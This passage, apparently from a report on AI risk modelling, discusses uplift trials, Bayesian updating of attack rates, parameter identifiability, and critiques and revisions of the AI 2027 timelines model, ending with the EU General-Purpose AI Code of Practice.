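In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomised 157 people to attempt simulated attacks with or without AI. The study ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5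 for people with technical backgrounds.

The novices gained most at the start, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to both basic skills and motivation to carry on. AI might therefore raise the number of attempts as well as the chance of success. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the measured uplift already reflects some mitigation.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's test of one of its own models before release. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study confirmed a material uplift only for the radiological plans. A graded plan is weaker evidence than a completed task, because the specialists' scores are themselves judgements about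 whether a plan would work.

The design also makes one of the study's two comparisons hard to interpret. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and improved them with it on the second. The group that never used the model did not return for the second day, so there is no way to tell how much a second day of work without the model would have improved the plans. The comparison between people who started with the model and people who started without it does not have this problem.

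Trials take too long to run before every release. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, a co-author of Active Site's trial reports that four new leading models came out during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks still mean what analysts think they mean, and recommends registering predictions beforehand. For a risk model, the most useful predictions to register would be the coefficients it already uses.

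### Learning from years without an attack

Incident records can also update an estimate, even when they contain no incidents. Suppose attacks of some kind occur at random at an unknown average rate. A convenient way to describe the uncertainty about that rate is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has two parameters, a shape and a rate. If n attacks occur in T years, Bayes' rule gives another gamma distribution, with n added to the shape and T added to the rate parameter. Its mean is:

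Expected attacks per year = (shape + n) ÷ (rate + T)

With a prior of shape 0.5 and rate 0.5, the expected number of attacks is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1 a year. After four years without an attack, it falls to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.11 a year. The analyst is at first 95% sure that the true rate is below 3.8 a year, and after the four years is 95% sure that it is below 0.43. If there had been one attack in the four years, the expected rate would be 1.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.33 a year.

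The update is so large because the prior has only as much weight as half a year of observation. An analyst who was surer of her starting estimate might set both the shape and the rate to 5. The prior mean would still be 1, but four years with no events would lower the estimate only to 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. She should therefore be ready to explain the strength of the prior as well as its mean.

For the catastrophes that matter most, a few years without one barely change the estimated risk. Righetti's baseline is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year. A gamma prior with shape 0.5 and that mean has a rate parameter of 333, so four years without an epidemic would lower the estimate from 0.150% to 0.148%.

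The calculation also assumes that records are complete and that the rate is constant. If investigators detect only half of all attacks, four years without a recorded attack provide only as much evidence as two years of complete records, and the expected rate in the first example is 0.20 instead of 0.11. A rising rate changes the estimate more. If the rate doubles every year as AI improves, and the prior describes the latest year, the four years provide only as much evidence as 1.9 years at the latest rate (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛). The estimate is then 0.21 for the latest year and 0.42 for the coming year, nearly four times the figure that ignores the trend. Nobody can infer the doubling from four years without a recorded attack, so that assumption has to come from another source.

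### Why the total cannot set each coefficient

Even an analyst who knew exactly how many attacks succeed each year could not work out the intent weight or the mitigation effectiveness from that number, because the model multiplies them and the records show only the product. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable because different combinations of values predict the same data, so collecting more of that data cannot show which combination is right.

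The next table uses the earlier invented example of 10,000 capable people, in which each willing person makes one attempt a year with a 6% chance of success before safeguards.

| Intent weight | Attempts per year | Mitigation effectiveness | Successes per year | Successes if the safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

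All three rows predict the same number of successful attacks as long as nothing changes, but their predictions of what would happen if the safeguards failed differ tenfold. A developer needs the second prediction to judge whether the safeguards are worth keeping.

Bayesian updating can hide the difficulty but does not remove it. In the previous section's example, the 90% ranges allowed the intent weight to be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, the uplift factor by 3 and the harm per success by 2. Suppose losses turn out to be a tenth of the prediction, and the analyst knows this precisely. With independent lognormal priors, Bayes' rule divides the correction among the coefficients in proportion to their variances on a log scale. It reduces the intent weight by a factor of 5.7, the uplift factor by 1.5 and the harm by 1.2. The data determine the product of these reductions, which is 10, but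 the split depends entirely on the ranges the analyst chose beforehand. If she had been less sure about the uplift factor than about intent, the same losses would have reduced the uplift factor most.

When an analyst adjusts only one coefficient to match past losses, that coefficient absorbs the errors in the rest of the model. For example, losses may be low because the AI system gives bad advice. If the analyst instead lowers the intent weight until the predicted losses match the records, the model will fit the past but underestimate losses once a better system comes out.

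In the language-model group of Active Site's trial, 12 of 77 participants completed the molecular cloning task, which involved choosing the right materials and method and then doing the work by hand. According to the original coding, 56 had requested the right materials, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle, with a success rate of 12 in 56, or 21%. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. That makes the success rate for the hands-on work as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

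Both versions give 12 successes out of 77, but they lead to different forecasts for a better model. If that model gave perfect advice to the 60 participants who had requested any materials, about 13 would complete the task at a 21% success rate, hardly more than the original 12, and about 25 would at a 41% rate. The higher figure may be too optimistic, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at manual work.

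The notebooks helped because they recorded an intermediate step. Risk modellers can look for similar records for each coefficient. Account bans and police cases provide some evidence about the number of attempts, as a randomised trial does for uplift and tests by hired attackers do for safeguards. In the table above, a reliable count of 50 attempts a year would be enough to pick out the last row, provided that the 6% was right. Since many attempts go unnoticed, modellers would also have to estimate how many the count missed. That estimate is another coefficient, but it is easier to investigate than the intent weight.

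## Justifying parameter choices in public tools

An analyst who guesses how many attempts are missing from police records can explain the guess to her colleagues. If she puts the model on a website, strangers will see the number without the explanation. Many will mistake the default value for a research finding, and some will quote the output without its range. But they can also change the inputs, read the code and find mistakes that her colleagues missed.

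The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a website on when AI will automate coding. The site opened with the inputs of his colleague Eli Lifland, and a note on the page explained this. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that four newspapers nevertheless presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

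Newspapers also compared different statistics. In April 2025 the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, roughly two and a half years later, and Lifland's to January 2035, roughly three and a half years later. A reader who compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with Lifland's new median would see a delay of about eight years.

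### Righetti's calculator

The public calculator for Righetti's biological risk model lets readers enter their own assumptions and see how the results change. Each scenario needs 14 numbers, because four of the six parameters have a separate value for each of the three groups. Someone who rejects the higher intent weight for PhDs can lower it and see the baseline risk fall.

Righetti explains where the values come from, including past cases, comparable events, interviews and a forecasting survey. The quality of this support varies a lot. An analyst can look up roughly how many people have a science degree, but no data supports the doubling of intent weights in the AI scenario, and a calculator shows both inputs in the same way.

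The results are also easily reported without their ranges. Righetti's abstract gives his central estimates and mentions high uncertainty, but the ranges appear only in the executive summary. Some of those ranges look more exact than they are. The range for baseline deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year, and "about 100" would have been a more honest lower limit.

A calculator should show a range for the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it, as well as a range for each risk. The ranges for the two risks overlap, so readers may wrongly conclude that AI makes no clear difference. But the two scenarios share most of their uncertain coefficients. If all the true intent weights are a tenth of Righetti's estimates, for example, both risks fall tenfold and AI still multiplies the risk by about seven.

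### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The supporting material included a model to forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

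The simpler of the model's two versions uses METR's time horizons. An 80% time horizon of one hour means an AI system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This version starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it until it reaches the length that a forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

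Lifland put a 45% probability on growth that keeps accelerating, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take:

Time = T × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] ÷ a

If T is 4.5 months and a is 0.1, the total cannot exceed 45 months, however many doublings the forecaster requires. The table assumes 2,000 working hours a year and omits any speed-up from AI helping with research, which the full model includes.

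| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |

Lifland's required horizon was 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the forecast by 28 months on the steady curve but by only eight on the accelerating one. Choosing the accelerating curve makes the required horizon nearly irrelevant, so anyone who varied only that input would wrongly conclude that the forecast was robust.

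The blogger titotal (2025) pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after reading the code. The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon either. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

Lifland answers this in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). He thinks the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but visitors who change one input at a time have no way of knowing that the two should change together.

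He also argues for acceleration on the grounds that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But this does not show which accelerating curve is right, or when the acceleration starts. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

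### What the code revealed

Running the model backwards exposed a mistake in how it interpolated AI's effect on research speed. It implied that research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated a gain of 3% to 30% from AI. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, and it used their geometric mean, 3.06, as the halfway speed. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the speed-up above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those is 0.87, so the halfway speed should have been 1.87.

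The group's preferred version of the model started from a different forecast, the date when AI would match the best human results on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the code did not use the curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates, with 80% ranges of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and clarified the text. It is fine to adjust a trend by judgement, but readers who saw the curve would naturally have assumed that it produced the forecast.

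A graph that the group shared widely did not come from the model either. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had used it to show that new AI systems were keeping up with their prediction. The AI Futures Project apologised, and later found an error in the graph's code. It also argued that a typical run of the real model would have made the new results seem to support its forecast more strongly.

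The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and removed an argument for acceleration that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion. The argument was that companies now release models sooner after training. Suppose a company released one model seven months after training it, and released the next a year later, one month after training it. The company finished training the two models 18 months apart but released them 12 months apart, so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest.

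The 45% probability of acceleration did not fall after that argument was dropped. Lifland later wrote that it should have been higher, for other reasons. He may be right, but his response shows that readers cannot tell from a list of published reasons how much each one contributed to the number.

### New data or changed judgement

The group has revised its forecast several times since then, for different reasons.

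| Revision | Main cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the April 2025 model | Critics found errors and weaknesses | Median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 |
| New model, December 2025 | A new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research | Median for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the April 2025 model |
| Update, April 2026 | New measurements and changed judgements | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 |

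The delays in the first two rows overlap, so they should not be added together. The first row uses Lifland's inputs and the simpler version of the model. The corrections also cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the interpolation error alone accounted for nine months of the 27-month delay. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in the group's views by December to better modelling than to new evidence. The delays mostly reflected changes to the model, but a newspaper reader could easily have attributed them to developments in AI.

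The April 2026 revision is harder to separate. It concerns an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group lists these changes, among others:

- It switched to a new version of METR's time horizons and added three newly tested systems.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
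- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The update does not give the effect of each change, but a simple calculation shows roughly how they compare. If the current horizon is one hour and the doubling time stays constant at 5.5 months, reaching a horizon of three years takes 69 months. Shortening the doubling time to 4 months saves 19 months, and then lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6. In the opposite order, lowering the requirement saves 9 months and shortening the doubling time saves 16. The lower requirement therefore explains between a quarter and a third of the change in this example, and it would explain less if the doublings became faster.

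Lifland's forecast suggests the same conclusion. His median also moved about a year and a half, from early 2032 to mid 2030, and the update lists no cut in his requirement. The comparison is rough because the two men use different inputs.

The group based the shorter doubling time partly on METR's new measurements and partly on a fresh look at the old ones. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, but this was a judgement, not a calculation. Another forecaster could have used the same system and kept the requirement at three years.

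AI Futures Project could have settled most of this by rerunning the model after each change and publishing the intermediate medians, as it did to isolate the nine-month correction. Its April medians may be out of date, since it published another update in August 2026 with additional forecasting methods.

### What the usual defences answer

Adjustable inputs are the most common answer to criticism. In presenting its December model, the AI Futures Project calls many of the values "intuitive guesses" and invites readers who disagree to change them. This works well when the dispute is about a single number, but it does not justify the default, which most visitors will never change, or fix a fault in the equations. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger describes setting the probability of accelerating growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious. The blogger still missed several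 of the problems that another blogger, titotal, found.

Expert review can show whether specialists find the estimates believable, as it did for Righetti, but it is worse at catching mistakes in execution. His report also went through double-blind peer review and was still published with a mislabelled row in its summary tables. The AI 2027 team had feedback from hundreds of people, but the interpolation error remained in code that was about 300 lines long. Most reviewers of a forecast read the text and judge whether the numbers sound right. A tool's owner should pay somebody else to run the code and reproduce the tables. A $500 bounty is small compared with the harm from a wrong forecast that a million people see.

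Ranges show an author's uncertainty only about the inputs that have them. In the original AI 2027 model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. That 10% had no range, though it was one of the most influential inputs. Lifland has since added one. A range can also be too narrow to test anything. The group tried values from 1.75 to 2.25 for the highest possible RE-Bench score and reported that the changes made little difference. The target was 1.5, so AI could reach it at every value they tried. As titotal noted, AI would never have reached the target if the highest possible score were 1.4.

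Offering more than one set of default values makes it harder to mistake one person's opinion for a finding. Righetti's reviewers supply a second set of values for his model, and the original AI 2027 forecast displayed results from three sources, with medians from 2027 to 2032. After the newspapers' mistake, the AI Futures Project replaced Lifland's inputs with Kokotajlo's as the default on its site. That fixes the attribution, but visitors still see one forecaster's answer first, so showing both answers side by side would be better.

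When the same model is run with two sets of inputs, any fault in its equations affects both runs. A different model is a better check on the equations, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the simplified and original versions give different results, readers can ask which of the extra assumptions is responsible.

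### A record for each parameter

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if each number had come with a record of its origin. The table shows a completed record for the intent weight in this report's invented example, in which 10,000 people could attempt an attack.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of people able to carry out the attack who attempt it at least once in a calendar year, without AI assistance |
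| Value | 1 in 1,000 (the panel's median) |
| Range | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, with 90% confidence |
| Evidence | Police and company records show 4 attempts a year. The panel thinks that they miss 60% of attempts, which makes 10 |
| Who judged | Three criminologists, three incident investigators and two forecasters, answering privately after a discussion in March 2026. One works for an AI developer |
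| Dissent | Two investigators chose 1 in 100, because they think that the records miss about 96% of attempts |
| Sensitivity | Across the range, expected harm runs from $300,000 to $30 million a year. No other input matters as much |
| What would change it | An audit showing that the records miss fewer than 30% or more than 90% of attempts |
| Version history | 1.0, January 2026: 1 in 2,500, from the records alone. 1.1, March 2026: 1 in 1,000, after the panel allowed for missed attempts. No new data |

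The record shows that the estimate depends mainly on the 60%, which is a guess. A critic can challenge that figure directly instead of calling the whole model speculative. The dissenters' value would raise the expected harm tenfold, so users should be able to select it without working out the number themselves.

The version history should state whether each change came from new data, a correction or a change of mind, and how far it moved the result. Kokotajlo's entry for April 2026 might read: "I cut the required horizon from three years to one, based on my judgement after using Opus 4.6. This moved the median by six months." The six-month figure is invented, because the group has not published the actual effect.

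Writing down in advance what would change a value also makes it harder to explain away unwelcome results. But the condition has to be something that could realistically happen, so "a confirmed catastrophe" would be useless as a condition for raising an intent weight.

### Scoring the evidence

Two parameters can have the same range even though one comes from experiments and the other from a guess. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation to show the difference and set it out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). It is called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the value, its unit of measurement and its range. The assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the range, and the pedigree describes how people produced the number.

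Assessors usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The version below is close to one that Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues applied to environmental models in 2005.

| Score | Fit to the quantity | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments or large direct samples | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same quantity |
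| 3 | Good measure | Field data or small direct samples | Reliable and common method | Independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
| 2 | Correlated, but a different quantity | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable, but with limited agreement | Measurements that are only partly independent |
| 1 | Weakly related | Educated guess | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
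| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

The invented intent weight might score 2 for fit, because not all attempts are recorded. Its empirical basis scores 1 because, although the records are field data, six of the ten estimated attempts are an educated guess. The panel's method could score 2, and validation scores 0. An uplift factor from Active Site's laboratory trial might score 3 for fit to novices' laboratory work and 4 for its empirical basis, but its validation score would also be low until someone repeated the trial.

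These scores should not be averaged, because they are ordinal, like the weights in scoring tools, and a good method cannot make up for a lack of data. It is more useful to read the pedigree alongside the sensitivity analysis. An input with weak evidence can stay as it is if it has little influence on the result. If its influence is large, as with the intent weight here, it should appear next to the headline result with at least two alternative values.

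Pedigree scores are also judgements, and developers may rate their own evidence generously, so outsiders should score the most influential parameters too. Still, readers can learn from a score of 1 that a value is an "educated guess", which they could not learn from the range alone.

### The argument about false precision

In titotal's view, a model needs either a strong conceptual basis or a good match with past data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and the AI 2027 model had neither. He thought that putting yearly forecasts on such shaky beliefs would "cement overconfidence", and that even the model's wide distributions understated the real uncertainty. He drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, and their dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never. He advised making plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

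Lifland replies that people cannot avoid the question. Someone who goes to law school pays now for a benefit over decades, so ignoring AGI when deciding whether to go amounts to assuming that it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" alone is not enough to guide the decision, because it could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to AI executives who expect AGI very soon, and these lead to different plans. He prefers a flawed model with adjustments to intuition alone, and argues that publishing the model lets others correct it.

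Righetti similarly argues for using numbers in terrorism research, where forecasts have often been too vague to check. He agrees with Aven and Renn (2009) that such analyses should be "semi-quantitative", combining estimates with qualitative considerations. He also notes that two specialists on nuclear terrorism, Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009), reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. That is a reason not to trust either total, but because both wrote down their inputs, a reader can see where they disagree.

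In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi argues that titotal several times demanded too close a match with past data. For AI risk models, that standard would rule out nearly everything, since there is so little past data to match. Decisions would still depend on judgement, because a company that releases an AI system without a risk estimate has decided that the risk is acceptable.

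The objection to presentation is stronger. One commenter on titotal's post rejected the "least-bad forecast" defence because being the best available does not make a forecast good. Lifland admitted that he had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared readers would dismiss the work, and that this might have been motivated reasoning. Critics would have had much less to object to if the disclaimer had been there from the start.

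The two sides are closer than the title of titotal's post suggests. He does not object to rough models as an exercise, and the AI Futures Project does not want anyone to trust its model completely. They still disagree about how much a weak model should influence a decision. One way to settle this in a particular case is to check whether the decision changes across the plausible inputs. If a safeguard is worth its cost at an intent weight of 1 in 10,000, it is also worth it at 1 in 100, so the exact figure within that range does not matter. If the decision changes within the range, the publisher should give the value at which it changes instead of a single estimate of risk.

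### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models.

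The Code allows risk estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A developer may give a probability distribution, or a table that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. It may also just rate a risk "moderate", or describe it as unlikely with a high impact. The Code calls for state-of-the-art estimation methods but does not prescribe one, so it does not oblige anyone to publish an intent weight or an uplift factor.

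Its requirements for the reasoning are stricter. Developers must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and in how well their safeguards work. A parameter record would supply much of this material, particularly the entries for range, evidence and what would change the value.

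The public will see less than regulators. Under the Code, developers need to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. So a company could give regulators a full set of coefficients and publish only the word "moderate", which outsiders could not test.
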